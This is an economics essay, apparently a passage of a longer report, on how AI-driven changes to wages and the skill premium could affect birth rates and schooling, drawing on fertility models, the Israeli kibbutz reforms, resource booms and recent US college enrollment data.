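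The response is also large when the parameters are chosen to match data rather than invented. De la Croix and Doepke chose theirs so that the American population would stay constant and education spending would be 7.3% of GDP, as in the United States. Setting η to zero in their formulas raises births from 2.0 to 4.6 per couple. But their η of 0.635 comes from Brazil, where the least educated women had 2.74 times as many children as the most educated, the largest ratio in their data. In their model this ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − η), and they chose η to make that limit 2.74. Less educated Brazilian women may also have had more children because they married earlier or had less access to contraception. The value also fits estimates of how much schooling adds to earnings, but those estimates do not measure what parents would do if it added nothing.

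The collapse in births in Case B also depends on an assumption, because it occurs only when g is added to the model and its price is held fixed. In de la Croix and Doepke's original model, raising and schooling children requires only parents' and teachers' time, so a tenfold fall in all wages would change neither births nor schooling, just like the general pay rise described earlier.

The model leaves out other limits on family size. It lets parents have a fractional number of children, such as 1.84, and ignores separation and the risk of waiting until it is too late to have children. It also omits competition between parents for places at good schools, which could keep spending on education high even if skill itself earned nothing. The model is more useful for showing which prices and incomes matter than for predicting how many children people will have.

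### Children as support in old age

People may also want children because they expect help from them later. Hannusch and Yum model this by assuming that each child gives an elderly parent an amount v and the government pays a pension ψ. A parent of n children then lives on vn + ψ in old age.

Without a pension, the amount v that each child can give a parent does not affect births. If AI cut v to a tenth, an extra child would bring in less money, but the parent would be poorer and need the money more. With logarithmic satisfaction, these effects cancel exactly. They do not cancel when the parent also has a pension ψ to live on. Births then depend on the ratio ψ/v, and people have fewer children when the pension is large compared with v.

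Case A includes this motive if consumption in old age has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for consumption earlier in life. Without a pension, couples then have 4.6 children. As the pension grows relative to v, the number falls back towards 3.7, which is how many they have when children no longer matter for old age.

AI could move the ratio in either direction. In Case B, a pension funded by taxes on wages would shrink along with what children could give, leaving the ratio about the same. A pension funded by taxes on capital might keep its value while children's help shrank, and births would fall. The largest effect would probably come from Case C in a country where few people now have pensions. A generous transfer would give old people an income that did not depend on their children. If support in old age had been the main reason for having children, the transfer could reduce births by more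 than the end of school fees raised them.

### Caring how well children will live

In the model so far, the general level of wages in the next generation has no effect on births. Suppose parents care about their children's total income, n × h × w′, where w′ is the wage their children will face. Then

ln(n × h × w′) = ln(n × h) + ln w′

The last term does not depend on how many children the parents have. A couple who expected their children to be destitute would therefore have as many as an identical couple who expected them to prosper, which is hard to believe.

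The economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker proposed a different account in the late 1980s. In their model, parents' satisfaction includes that of their children, which in turn includes that of the grandchildren, and so on down the family line. Economists call this dynastic altruism. A common way to write it is

U = u(c) + βn^(1−ε)U′

U is the parent's lifetime satisfaction and U′ is each child's. β measures how much parents care about their children, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, makes each additional child count less than the one before. Another child adds more to U when U′ is high, so people have more children when they expect those children to live well.

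A simple version looks only one generation ahead and uses square roots:

√c + β√(n × y)

Here y is each child's future income. Suppose β is set so that couples in Case A still have 3.7 children when they expect y to be 1. If they instead expect y to be 0.1, they have 0.5 children, even though their own income and the cost of a child are unchanged. Births could therefore fall years before wages do, among people with secure jobs who fear their children will never have one.

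The square root is also a modelling choice. With a function that levels off faster than a logarithm, such as −1/c − β/(n × y), poor prospects lead to more births, because parents make up for low income per child by having more children. With a logarithm, prospects do not affect the number of births. Economists therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether pessimism about AI would reduce births. It depends on whether parents who expect hard times for their children think each child is less worth having, or want more children so that the siblings can rely on one another.

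Parents who own capital can also leave their children shares instead of paying for schooling. Hannusch and Yum analyse a similar problem with farmland. When families divide land among all their children, the children's total income grows in proportion to n^α, where n is the number of children and α is less than 1 because small plots are less productive. Parents then have fewer children than they would if total income grew in proportion to n. Hannusch and Yum cite research finding that in sub-Saharan Africa, women from ethnic groups that leave all the land to one heir have about one more child each than women from groups that divide it.

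Dividing shares among heirs does not make them less productive, but an extra heir does not add to the total. α is therefore close to 1 for a child who works and brings in new income, and 0 for a child who only takes part of a fixed inheritance. If parents put the same 23% weight on children as in the example above, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces births by 43%. As AI shifts income from work to capital, families that own capital might therefore have fewer children to avoid splitting the inheritance. A public transfer to every adult would not have this effect, because each additional child would grow up to receive one.

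### Models of AI and births

Economists have begun to model directly how AI and robots affect births. Three such papers predict more births in their main results, but for different reasons.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, simulates a temporary 1% rise in the productivity of AI. Wages rise by about 0.03% and births rise very slightly. Children in this model cost only time, so parents have no school fees to save and no goods to buy for them. The number of children is

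n = (w + d)/(w × constant)

where d is income from owning firms. Yango attributes the extra births to the income effect of higher wages. But the formula is the same as (1 + d/w)/constant, so a rise in w alone reduces births. The increase has to come from profits growing faster than wages.

Under the same formula, births can rise while wages collapse. At Yango's parameter values, d is about 13% of w. If wages fell by 90% and d stayed the same, births would rise from 2.0 to about 4.0 per household, much as in Case C. If d disappeared instead, births would fall only to 1.8, however low the wage. The model cannot produce the steep fall in births of Case B because, in the model, parents never have to buy anything for a child.

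Yango reports that the effects on wages and births reverse only if AI replaces labour very easily, with an elasticity of substitution above about 3, compared with 2 in the main simulations. In simulations above that threshold, wages do fall, but by Yango's description the rise in births fades to almost nothing and does not reverse.

Yango calls an elasticity above 3 implausible because estimates for other kinds of capital are much lower. But the threshold is 3 only if the elasticity between ordinary capital and the combination of labour and AI is 1. If that elasticity is 0.6, which is within the range of estimates Yango cites for capital and labour, the threshold drops to about 1.8, and AI would lower wages even in the main simulations. Estimates from past machines are also of little use for Cases B and C, which assume machines that can replace people in nearly all work.

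Displaced workers are the subject of Almeida and Sequeira (2023), in *Fertility choices, Demographics and Automation*. When robots become 10% more productive in their model, the share of tasks requiring training that robots perform rises from 50% to 61%. Displaced workers' wages fall by 3.4% relative to GDP, and their births rise by 3.4%. The formula behind this is

n = ζc/(F + wl)

where ζ (zeta) measures how much the household wants children, l is the time each child takes and F is a fixed cost per child that covers education, health care and other goods. The 3.4% rise assumes that F is zero and that the household's consumption keeps pace with GDP.

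The result depends on the assumption about consumption, which is that displaced workers share in the gains from automation even though their wages have fallen behind. This puts them in something like Case C. If their consumption fell by 3.4% relative to GDP along with their wages, births would not change. If F were also above zero and kept pace with GDP, births would fall, as in Case B. Almeida and Sequeira find that fixed costs make the rise in births smaller and say these costs could reverse it. Schooling is part of F, so parents in their model cannot respond to a lower skill premium by buying less schooling.

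Miyake (2025), in *Algorithm Impact on Fertility and R&D Sector*, assumes that AI reduces the time and money parents need to bring up each child. Births rise as a result, but the paper doesn't estimate by how much. Its introduction links falling births in rich countries to AI's effect on the pay of skilled and unskilled workers, but its equation for births doesn't include this link and takes the cost of education per child as given.

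When parents can choose how much schooling to buy, the model at the start of this section supports only half of Miyake's result. With η still at 0.6, halving the time each child takes raises births from 1.6 to 2.4 per couple. But halving the price of schooling reduces births slightly, to 1.5. Parents buy more than twice as much schooling for each child, so they spend a little more on it in total. As long as skill still raises wages, AI childcare could therefore raise the birth rate, while AI tutors that made schooling cheaper could lower it.

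## A community where schooling did not raise pay: the Israeli kibbutz

In the previous section's model, parents stop paying for school once skill no longer raises pay, and in Case C they have eight children. Israeli collective communities (kibbutzim, singular kibbutz) allow a rough check, because their members used to share all income equally. About a quarter of members worked outside the community and handed over their salaries. An engineer and a dishwasher had the same budget, so the return to schooling was close to zero. The kibbutz also fed, clothed and looked after members' children, and gave larger families larger homes.

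Most kibbutzim gave up this system after a financial crisis. When Israel raised interest rates in 1985 to stop inflation, many kibbutzim had debts they could not repay. Living standards fell and members left. From the late 1990s, kibbutzim began paying members roughly what their work would earn elsewhere. *How Responsive is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies* (Abramitzky and Lavy, 2014) likens the change to a cut in income tax from 100% to marginal rates of 20–50%. In the pay records of two reformed kibbutzim, each year of schooling raised pay by about 8%, as in the rest of Israel. Before the reform, everyone in one kibbutz earned 8,661 shekels a month. Afterward, members with no more than a high-school education averaged 7,980 and those with a master's degree averaged 10,060.

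### How schooling changed when it began to pay

Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev (2019), in *The Effect of Changes in the Skill Premium on College Degree Attainment*, compare 32 kibbutzim that reformed in 1998–99 with 29 that reformed in 2004–05. They don't use kibbutzim that never reformed as the comparison group because those were richer, which would mix the effect of pay with the effect of wealth. They count how many people aged 22–27 earned a bachelor's degree over about four years. They chose this age range because Israelis start university late due to military service.

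Among people who were that age in 1995–96, before any reform, the share was 4.1% in the early group and 4.6% in the late group. Among those who were that age in 2001–02, when only the early group had reformed, it was 11.0% in the early group and 8.2% in the late group. The share therefore rose by 6.9 percentage points where pay had changed and 3.6 points where it had not. The 3.3-point difference is the estimated effect of the reform, a 40% increase on the late group's 8.2%. The gap closed once the late group had also reformed.

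This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Their family backgrounds and earlier trends were similar, which supports the assumption. Members of the late group may have seen the reform coming and started studying more, in which case 3.3 points is too low. But the count includes only degrees finished within the period, so part of the rise could come from people graduating sooner. In the published version of the study, Abramitzky and colleagues also use young adults in Tel Aviv, who had no kibbutz reform to anticipate, as the comparison group and get 3.5 points.

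Abramitzky and Lavy had earlier used the same method on high-school students, with 74 early and 33 late kibbutzim. Israeli students take national exams to earn a matriculation certificate, which universities require for admission. The table combines the results of the two studies. Effects are in percentage points, except for exam scores.

| Outcome | Level without the reform | Effect | Effect on males | Effect on females |
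|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 95% | +3.3 | +5.1 | +1.2 |
| Average exam score | 70.6 | +3.5 | +4.8 | +2.6 |
| Matriculation certificate | 55% | +4.9 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| Certificate good enough for university | 52% | +6.0 | +5.5 | +3.1 |
| Bachelor's degree | 8.2% | +3.3 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Bachelor's degree in science | 2.2% | +3.8 | +2.4 | +5.5 |

Many of these estimates are imprecise. The effect on matriculation certificates, every high-school result for girls, and the differences between boys and girls could all be due to chance. The effects were larger where the reform went further. Three years of high school under full market pay raised the share of students qualified for university by 10 percentage points, compared with 2.5 under a partial reform.

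Students whose mothers had at most twelve years of schooling seem to have responded most. Their matriculation rate rose by 11.6 points, while the rate for students with better-educated mothers fell by 3.1 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. When Abramitzky and Lavy control for other changes that kibbutzim made in the 1990s, such as charging for meals and electricity, the gap narrows to 9.3 points against 2.2 and is no longer statistically significant. Less educated parents generally lost income in the reform, so their children should have studied less if money had been holding students back. The higher return to schooling is therefore a more likely explanation.

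The whole rise in degrees was in science. The reform had no clear effect on humanities or social science degrees overall, although women moved from social science towards biology, chemistry and computer science. Most of the response came from people who had taken advanced mathematics at school. Their chance of getting a degree rose by 18 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for everyone else. People without that preparation could not take up engineering at 24 in response to the higher pay.

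The long-run effect on the high-school students is less clear. When they were about 28 to 33, those from early-reforming kibbutzim had only 0.05 more years of higher education than those from late-reforming ones, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. More of the early group had gone to colleges, which are easier to enter than universities. But by then the late kibbutzim had also reformed, so both groups had spent years in which a degree would raise their pay.

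### How much members studied when it did not pay

Before the reform, about 95% of kibbutz students finished high school and about 55% earned a matriculation certificate. The national matriculation rate for high-school seniors shortly afterwards was about 52%. Kibbutz students, who had no financial reward for studying, did about as well as the average Israeli student. Their mothers averaged more than thirteen years of schooling, so one might have expected them to do better.

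Many kibbutz members also had degrees. The best evidence comes from *Changing the Cost of Children and Fertility* (Ebenstein, Hazan and Simhon, 2014), a study of births that uses census records of married or formerly married members. In the kibbutzim that had not privatised by 2005, 35% of these members aged 25–40 in 1995 had a degree. Those who later left were more educated, but 32% of those who stayed had a degree.

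Education had also been rising while pay was equal. In the same kibbutzim, only 8% of members aged 50–75 had degrees. Matriculation rates were rising by about 2.5 points a year before the reform, so the reform's estimated effect of 4.9 points equals about two years of that trend. Most of the increase was due to something other than members' pay. New colleges opened across Israel in the 1990s, and the kibbutzim needed teachers, doctors and engineers.

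The kibbutz and the state paid for schooling, so these figures show how much time and effort people put into studying but not what parents would pay for it. The earlier model's prediction that parents would stop paying could therefore still be correct, even if most of their children finished high school. For much of the kibbutz's history, members also voted on who could go to university and what they could study, so some who wanted a degree may not have been able to get one.

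### Births before and after privatisation

Kibbutz women had about 0.45 more children than women in Israeli cities. In the cities, more educated women had fewer children, but Ebenstein and colleagues find no such pattern in the kibbutz. *Equality and fertility in the kibbutz* (1993) also reported that a parent's education reduced births in the city but had a weaker effect or none in the kibbutz. The economist Yoram Ben-Porath proposed an explanation in the 1970s. A doctor who spent a year looking after a baby gave up no more income than a cook did, because neither kept a salary.

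The earlier model fails badly here. The full price of a child was near zero for kibbutz parents, and the model predicts that the number of children grows without limit as that price approaches zero. Kibbutz couples had about three. Pregnancy, tiredness, the wish for time to themselves and their neighbours' disapproval all limited family size, and the model includes none of these.

Between 1996 and 2005, 166 of 259 kibbutzim privatised, meaning that families earned their own pay and bore most of the cost of food, clothing, housing and day care. Ebenstein and colleagues used the 1995 census to identify women living on a kibbutz and counted the children they had by 2008, even if the women had since left. Women aged 35–39 in 1995 whose kibbutz privatised had 0.21 fewer children than those whose kibbutz did not, after adjusting for age, education and features of the kibbutz. For women aged 30–34,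 the difference was 0.16.

This comparison could mislead, since members voted on privatisation and may have voted differently depending on how many children they wanted. So the researchers make a second estimate from differences in wealth. Poor kibbutzim had little choice about privatising. If one kibbutz was about 2.7 times as wealthy as another, it was 12.3 percentage points less likely to privatise, and its women aged 35–39 had 0.072 more children. If wealth affected births only through privatisation, then privatisation reduced births by

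0.072 / 0.123 = 0.59 children per woman

or about a fifth of the average of three. The equivalent figure for women aged 30–34 is 0.65. The abstract of the published version, *Changing the Cost of Children and Fertility* (2016), also gives 0.65 as the fall in lifetime births. The margin of error is wide, and for the 35–39 group it runs from about 0.1 to 1.0.

Women did not start having children later, so the researchers conclude that couples gave up a last child. The effect appears mainly in large kibbutzim. Among women aged 30–34, the number of children fell by 0.77 in kibbutzim above the median size, with no detectable change in smaller ones. In a small community, the neighbours who paid for a fifth child knew the parents and could put social pressure on them.

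The results by education are less consistent than the researchers suggest. They stress that the fall was larger among women without degrees, who were more likely to lose income. That is true at ages 30–34 (0.81 against 0.35), but at ages 35–39 the fall was larger among graduates (0.77 against 0.50).

### Why the estimates of the fall in births differ

Three years earlier, the same researchers had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. Ebenstein, Hazan and Simhon (2011), in *Raising the Financial Costs of Children and Fertility Responses*, reported that births fell by 6–15% when children went from almost free to expensive. They argued that a fall this small meant other considerations must matter more, and concluded that money may matter less to family size than economists generally think.

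The 2011 draft used yearly births in each kibbutz from 1995 to 2005. Delayed births can distort these figures, and the draft had almost no information on people who had left. When the researchers compared each kibbutz with itself over time, they found a clear fall in births only in the year before privatisation. The 2014 draft improves on this by following individual women for thirteen years, wherever they live.

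But the estimate reaches 20% because of the method based on wealth, not the better data. The simple comparison in the 2014 draft gives a fall of 0.16 to 0.21 children, or 5–7%, close to the bottom of the earlier range. Another check in the same draft compares younger with older women within each kibbutz and gives a fall of 0.10, or about 3%, though it includes some women who had nearly finished having children.

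That method assumes that wealth affected births only through privatisation. Ebenstein and colleagues point out that women over 50, who had finished having children before the crisis, had about as many children in rich kibbutzim as in poor ones. This rules out a permanent effect of wealth, but wealth could have started to affect births during the crisis. Poor kibbutzim cut their child services more deeply, and their members had more reason to worry about the future whether or not their kibbutz privatised. The method counts any effect of these differences on births as an effect of privatisation. The researchers have a case for preferring the larger figure, because a yes-or-no measure of privatisation misses differences in how much of the cost parents had to bear. A fall of between 3% and 22% is a fair reading of the evidence, though the upper end needs more assumptions.

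### How far the comparison with AI holds

The return to schooling rose in the kibbutz, whereas AI would lower it, and a fall may not have an equal and opposite effect. Parents who grew up where degrees raised pay might keep sending their children to university out of habit or for status long after the wage reward had gone. The effect also depends on the starting return. Abramitzky and colleagues contrast their results with the weak response of Americans to a rising skill premium, and suggest that most people in the United States who were able to take technical degrees were already doing so. If they are right, a fall in the return from 8% to 6% might change little, and a fall from 2% to zero much more.

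Members could also leave, so the return to schooling was never zero. About a quarter of those aged 25–40 in 1995 had left by 2008. A student with a one-in-four chance of leaving for an economy that paid 8% more for each year of schooling could expect a return of about 2% per year. People could not leave AI behind this way unless some countries kept it out. Members who stayed in the sharing kibbutzim had 3.1 children on average, compared with 2.7 for those who left, so some of the gap in family size between kibbutz and city arose because people who wanted large families had a reason to stay.

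The outside economy mattered even to members who never considered leaving. A kibbutz that trained an engineer earned more, though the engineer's own budget hardly changed, so members had good reason to admire those who studied and to press others to study. If AI did the engineering just as well for less, the kibbutz would gain nothing from the training, and members would have less reason to encourage it. Kibbutz teenagers also attended high school with children from ordinary villages and sat the same national exams, so their schools prepared them for a labour market that rewarded skill.

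The fall in births is hard to interpret, mainly because privatisation changed several things at once. It made children more expensive, made parents' time worth money, raised the return to schooling and made incomes less equal. The earlier model predicts fewer births from each of the first three changes, and the data don't separate their effects. Parents choosing to have fewer children and give each one more schooling probably explains little of the fall, because the state still paid for schools and university fees were only about $3,500–4,500 a year. The kibbutz is therefore better evidence on what happens when children become cheaper to raise than on what happens when skill stops raising pay.

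### What carries over to Case C

A kibbutz before the reform resembled Case C more than the other cases, since members had a secure income that did not depend on their work. Reversing the effects of the reform therefore gives a rough estimate of how losing the skill premium would affect schooling in Case C. High-school completion would fall by a few percentage points, bachelor's degrees by a little over a quarter and science degrees by more than half. These figures probably understate the long-run fall, because kibbutz members could still use their education outside the kibbutz and their communities still benefited from it. However, the fall could also be smaller, because people living on transfers would have more time to study than kibbutz members, who had jobs.

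Graduates in Case C would probably no longer have fewer children than other people, since a year at home would cost everyone about the same small amount. The likely rise in births is far smaller than the model predicts. An increase of 3–22% in the current American rate of 1.57 births per woman would add 0.05 to 0.35 births, leaving the rate below replacement.

Even that may be too high for a transfer paid only to adults, because the kibbutz covered the cost of each additional child, while parents in Case C would still have to pay for food and another bedroom. A government that covered these costs too would be more like a kibbutz, especially a large one, because taxpayers do not know the families they support and cannot pressure them to stop at three children.

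Parents would also need to trust that the payments would last. Equal sharing survived mainly in kibbutzim with profitable industries or large reserves, and fewer than 20% of kibbutzim still practise it. In the 2011 draft, births fell while members were debating privatisation, before it took effect. A couple in Case C who expected a future government to cut the transfer might decide against another child while still receiving it.

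## Estimating how much education families would still buy

The kibbutz results, applied in reverse, suggest that people would earn a little over a quarter fewer bachelor's degrees if skill stopped raising pay. But kibbutz students risked little, since the community covered their fees and gave everyone the same budget. Most families elsewhere pay much of the cost of a degree themselves, in fees and lost wages, and have to decide whether it is worth the money.

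### How much a year of study has to add to pay

Suppose another year of study costs one year's pay and then raises pay by a fraction x in each of the next T years. If the family could have earned interest at a rate r instead, the raises are worth x × (1 − (1 + r)^−T)/r years of pay at the end of the year of study. The student breaks even when that equals 1, so

x = r/(1 − (1 + r)^−T)

The table uses an interest rate of 4%. In the last column, fees add half a year's pay to the cost.

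| Years the higher pay lasts | Pay rise needed without fees | Pay rise needed with fees |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 33.7% |

In the first worked example, each year of schooling raised pay by 8.3%, which is enough to repay the cost of that year if the raise lasts a whole career. The raise has to last about 17 years to repay the wages lost while studying, or about 33 years to repay the fees as well.

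An expected collapse in the skill premium can therefore make a degree a bad investment while graduates' pay is still as high as ever. Suppose a student who started a four-year degree in 2026 believed that AI would wipe out the premium in 2040. Graduation would bring only ten years of higher pay, so each year of study would need to raise pay by about 12% for the degree to break even.

Few students expect the premium to disappear on a particular date, but they might think it has some fixed chance of disappearing each year. If there are no fees, an 8.3% raise breaks even when that annual chance is about 3.6%, which means a 50% chance that the premium disappears within 19 years.

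If all wages fall, as in Case B, the timing of study also matters. A student who gives up $40,000 in pay to study for a year now, and later earns 8.3% more than a wage of $10,000, gains $830 a year, about 2% of the pay given up. Someone who studies after wages have fallen gains the same $830 a year but gives up only $10,000. People who expect Case B therefore have a reason to work while pay is good and study later.

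### Keeping options open

Suppose a degree costs 100 and pays 300 if the skill premium survives, and nothing if it doesn't. On average, the degree is worth buying if the premium has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving. Parents who thought the premium would probably disappear could therefore still have good reason to pay for university.

If a family can pay in stages, education can be worth buying even when the premium has less than a one-in-three chance of surviving. Suppose the first stage costs 30, the second costs 70, and the family learns between them whether the premium has survived. With a one-in-four chance of survival, buying the whole degree at the start loses 25 on average. Buying the first stage and continuing only if the premium has survived gains 0.25 × (300 − 70) − 30 = 27.5 on average. The first stage is worth buying whenever the chance of survival is above 13%. Economists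 call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

Uncertainty about AI should therefore discourage the early, cheap stages of education less than the late, expensive ones. Advanced mathematics at school takes some effort but keeps open the option of studying engineering, and in the kibbutz most of the extra degrees went to people who had taken it. But keeping that option open helps only if students learn what a degree will earn them before they have to pay for it. A student who enters university in 2027 will probably have to pay for most of the degree before knowing what it will earn them in the 2040s.

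The one-in-three rule also leaves out risk. A degree pays off if skilled work still pays well, but it adds almost nothing to income in Case B, when the family would need money most. Shares in companies that own AI would do better in that case. A cautious family might want better odds before paying for a degree, or might put some of the money into those shares.

### Past booms that drew young people out of school

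*Tight Labor Markets and the Demand for Education* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2005) applies similar reasoning to American teenagers deciding whether to finish high school. State schools charge no fees, so a teenager compares the extra pay that graduates earn over a career with the wages lost by staying in school. A short boom in unskilled work raises the lost wages a little but hardly changes graduates' extra career pay. A long boom also narrows the pay gap for many years, so it should lead more pupils to drop out.

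Oil shocks and new regulations raised the price of coal in the 1970s, and Appalachia had a long coal boom. Mining's share of all earnings in Kentucky rose from about 3% in 1969 to more than 9% in 1977. Miners needed little schooling, and in 1970 more than two-thirds had not finished high school. Black and colleagues compare coal areas of Kentucky and Pennsylvania with areas that had no coal. Among men aged 25–40 who had left school after tenth grade, hourly pay rose by $3.85 more in the coal areas than in the other areas. Among high-school graduates of the same age, it rose by only $1.08 more. High-school enrolment fell in coal counties relative to counties without coal.

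When coal prices dropped in the 1980s, the pay gap widened again and enrolment recovered. The coal counties therefore provide evidence on both a fall and a rise in the reward for schooling, while the kibbutz reform covers only a rise. Black and colleagues estimate that a lasting 10% increase in low-skilled earnings could reduce high-school enrolment by 5–7%.

Mexico had a much larger boom between 1986 and 2000, when jobs in export manufacturing grew from under 900,000 to more than 2.7 million. More than 80% of the workers had not finished high school. *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico* (Atkin, 2016) compares 14 year-groups of pupils in 1,808 local labour markets. Mexicans could leave school and take a formal job at 16, so a factory that opened in the year they turned 16 was more tempting than one that opened a few years later. For every 25 new jobs, one pupil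 left after grade 9 instead of staying until grade 12.

Factories might have gone to places where pupils were already leaving school. To rule this out, Atkin uses only large openings, closures, expansions and cuts by single firms, which are unlikely to depend on the choices of one year-group of teenagers. Pupils also responded more to new jobs for their own sex, as one would expect if the jobs were the cause. Many of these pupils left school while the wage reward for skill was still rising, as it was in Mexico until the mid-1990s.

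Fracking gave some American teenagers a similar choice. *Natural Resource Booms Human Capital and Earnings* (2023) describes how it raised pay for less educated workers in oil and gas, and how the gains spread to construction, hotels, transport and shops. The economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ayushi Narayan estimate that fracking raised the dropout rate among teenage boys by about 1 percentage point in 2011–15 in the average area with shale reserves. This is a weaker response to earnings than older studies found.

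*Housing Booms and Busts, Labor Market Opportunities, and College Attendance* (Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, 2015) studies older students during the housing boom of the 2000s by comparing American cities where house prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose most, young people could find good jobs without a degree, and fewer went to college, especially two-year colleges. The jobs disappeared in the bust, but the people who had skipped college during the boom remained less educated. Putting off a degree is therefore riskier than the option calculation suggests, because many people never return to it.

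AI would change the two sides of the decision differently from any of these booms:

| Event | Pay for young people who leave education | Pay gap between more and less educated workers |
|---|---|---|
| Coal boom | Rises | Narrows for many years |
| Mexican factories | Rises | Widens, then narrows |
| Fracking | Rises | Narrows for men |
| Housing boom | Rises | Narrows for a few years |
| AI in Case A | Stays the same | Disappears |
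| AI in Cases B and C | Falls | Disappears |

In all four booms, some pupils left school because they could earn more right away. AI would not raise their immediate pay, except in places where it made manual workers more valuable. The 5–7% estimate from the coal counties therefore probably overstates how much schooling would fall if AI narrowed the pay gap by a given amount. However, none of the booms came close to removing the gap.

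### Changing only what people expect

An experiment by the economist Robert Jensen, published in 2010, comes closer to isolating how the wage reward affects schooling. Eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much more high-school graduates earned. Jensen gave boys in randomly chosen schools the actual figures, and over the next four years they completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of schooling than boys in other schools. The poorest boys hardly responded, probably because their families could not afford to keep them in school.

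Changes in expectations also seem to affect students in rich countries. *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle* (Leibing, 2026) uses records of more than six million Germans who left school between 1995 and 2018 with the Abitur, the qualification that gives access to any university. When unemployment in their state was 1 percentage point above its long-run trend in their final school year, the share who went on to university within a year fell by about 2.1 percentage points. In surveys, students became more pessimistic about graduates' job prospects during downturns, but their view of apprenticeships changed little.

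These students were wrong to extrapolate from bad news, because German graduates are less vulnerable to recessions than other workers. Alarming reports about AI could reduce enrolment in the same way, whether or not they are right about the next forty years.

American students tend to do the opposite in a downturn. Barshay (2026) notes in *Americans may have soured on college* that enrolment surged between 2008 and 2011, when jobs were scarce, and fell as the job market recovered. Much of the American response comes from two-year community colleges. Germany lacks these, and its school-leavers can take a paid apprenticeship instead. If AI removed entry-level jobs, it could raise American college enrolment for a few years while lowering the value of a degree.

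### Why Americans responded little to a rising premium

The American college premium doubled between 1980 and 2000, yet the number of college graduates grew more slowly than before. According to Barshay, the share of high-school graduates going straight to college fell from 68% in 2014 to 63% in 2024, although the premium was still large. If students responded to pay as strongly as they did in the coal counties, we would expect enrolment to have boomed.

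Many people did not go to college because they had not learned enough mathematics, could not borrow enough, or did not know anyone who had gone. A higher salary at 30 could not have removed these obstacles. Jensen's poorest pupils and the kibbutz members without advanced mathematics had similar problems.

These obstacles can stop people from enrolling when the premium rises, but they would not keep enrolment up if it fell, because the people who now enrol already have the grades and the money to attend. Those who gain least from a degree would be the first to stop going. There may be many of them, since graduates' pay already overlaps considerably with that of people who stopped at high school. The weak response to the rising premium is therefore poor evidence that enrolment would fall only slightly if the premium collapsed.

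### What schooling gives besides pay

In a 2011 review, the economists Philip Oreopoulos and Kjell Salvanes collected evidence that schooling improves people's health, marriages and parenting, makes them more patient and trusting, and helps them find work they enjoy. Many students also like being at university. Oreopoulos and Salvanes concluded that such benefits are worth at least as much as the extra pay from schooling.

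If that is right and families act on it, losing the skill premium would barely reduce education, because benefits worth as much as an 8.3% raise would exceed the 5.1% break-even return even without extra pay. But the teenagers who left school for a Mexican factory or a Kentucky mine did not act as if they expected to lose that much. Oreopoulos and Salvanes suggest that some early leavers lack the decision-making skills that more schooling would have given them. The benefits may also be smaller than they look, if healthier and more patient people stay in school longer anyway.

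The evidence on health gives some support to the second explanation. A 2024 meta-analysis in *The Lancet Public Health* found that each year of education is associated with a roughly 2% lower risk of death. Damon Clark and Heather Royer had earlier found that two British laws forcing pupils to stay in school longer had little or no effect on health or mortality. Both results could be right if the extra year did less for pupils who did not want it than education does for people who choose it.

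Several of the other benefits depend on good jobs for graduates. As demand for skilled people fell, graduates would have less interesting work and less protection from unemployment, and a law degree might lose status if lawyers did. A graduate partner would still offer companionship but no longer a second high salary. The benefits to citizenship could survive, but they go largely to other people, so governments have more reason than parents to pay for them. Enjoyment is the most likely to last, because students can enjoy a subject even if it doesn't help them earn more.

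Students today mostly give work-related reasons for enrolling. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, based on a survey of 3,801 American students carried out with the Lumina Foundation in October 2025, lists gaining skills, higher pay and career fulfilment as the traditional motives. So far, AI has also given some people a reason to study. The report finds that about one student in seven enrolled partly to prepare for AI and other new technology, and 12% enrolled partly because they worried about what AI would do to the job market.

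### Students have changed subject more than they have left

American colleges had 0.2% more students and 0.6% more undergraduates in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). These early figures come from about 46% of institutions. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, put undergraduate growth for the previous autumn at 2.4%, but the Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which had much fuller coverage, put it at 1.2%. The small rise in 2026 could therefore become a small fall when the final figures come out in January.

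College enrolment of 18-year-olds fell by 0.7%. American births peaked in 2007, so there were slightly fewer 18-year-olds, and the share of them going to college may not have fallen. Master's enrolment fell by 3.7%, but this was the first year of new limits on graduate student loans.

Enrollment in individual subjects changed much more. At four-year colleges, the number of undergraduates studying computer and information science fell by 12.4% in 2026, while the number in health subjects rose by 6.2%. Computer science had already shrunk in 2025. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025. The 2025 figure is still almost twice the 2015 one, so part of the decline may be the end of an unusual boom.

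Some of the missing students are studying something similar. Data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Others are adding AI to an unrelated subject. Fortune (2026) interviewed a psychology student in Virginia who was taking a minor in AI with no background in coding.

Two analyses of these changes seem to disagree. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the bank Goldman Sachs scored more than 180 majors by the risk that AI would displace workers in the jobs their graduates take. In the 2025–26 academic year, enrolment in computer science and computer programming each fell by more than 10%, while health care and engineering grew by about 3% on average. Goldman found no such pattern before 2024–25.

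Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, find that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Growth in engineering and other exposed degrees more than made up for the fall in computer science. They measure exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with, whether by replacing the worker or making the worker more productive. Engineering is therefore among the most exposed degrees in their analysis but among the gainers in Goldman's.

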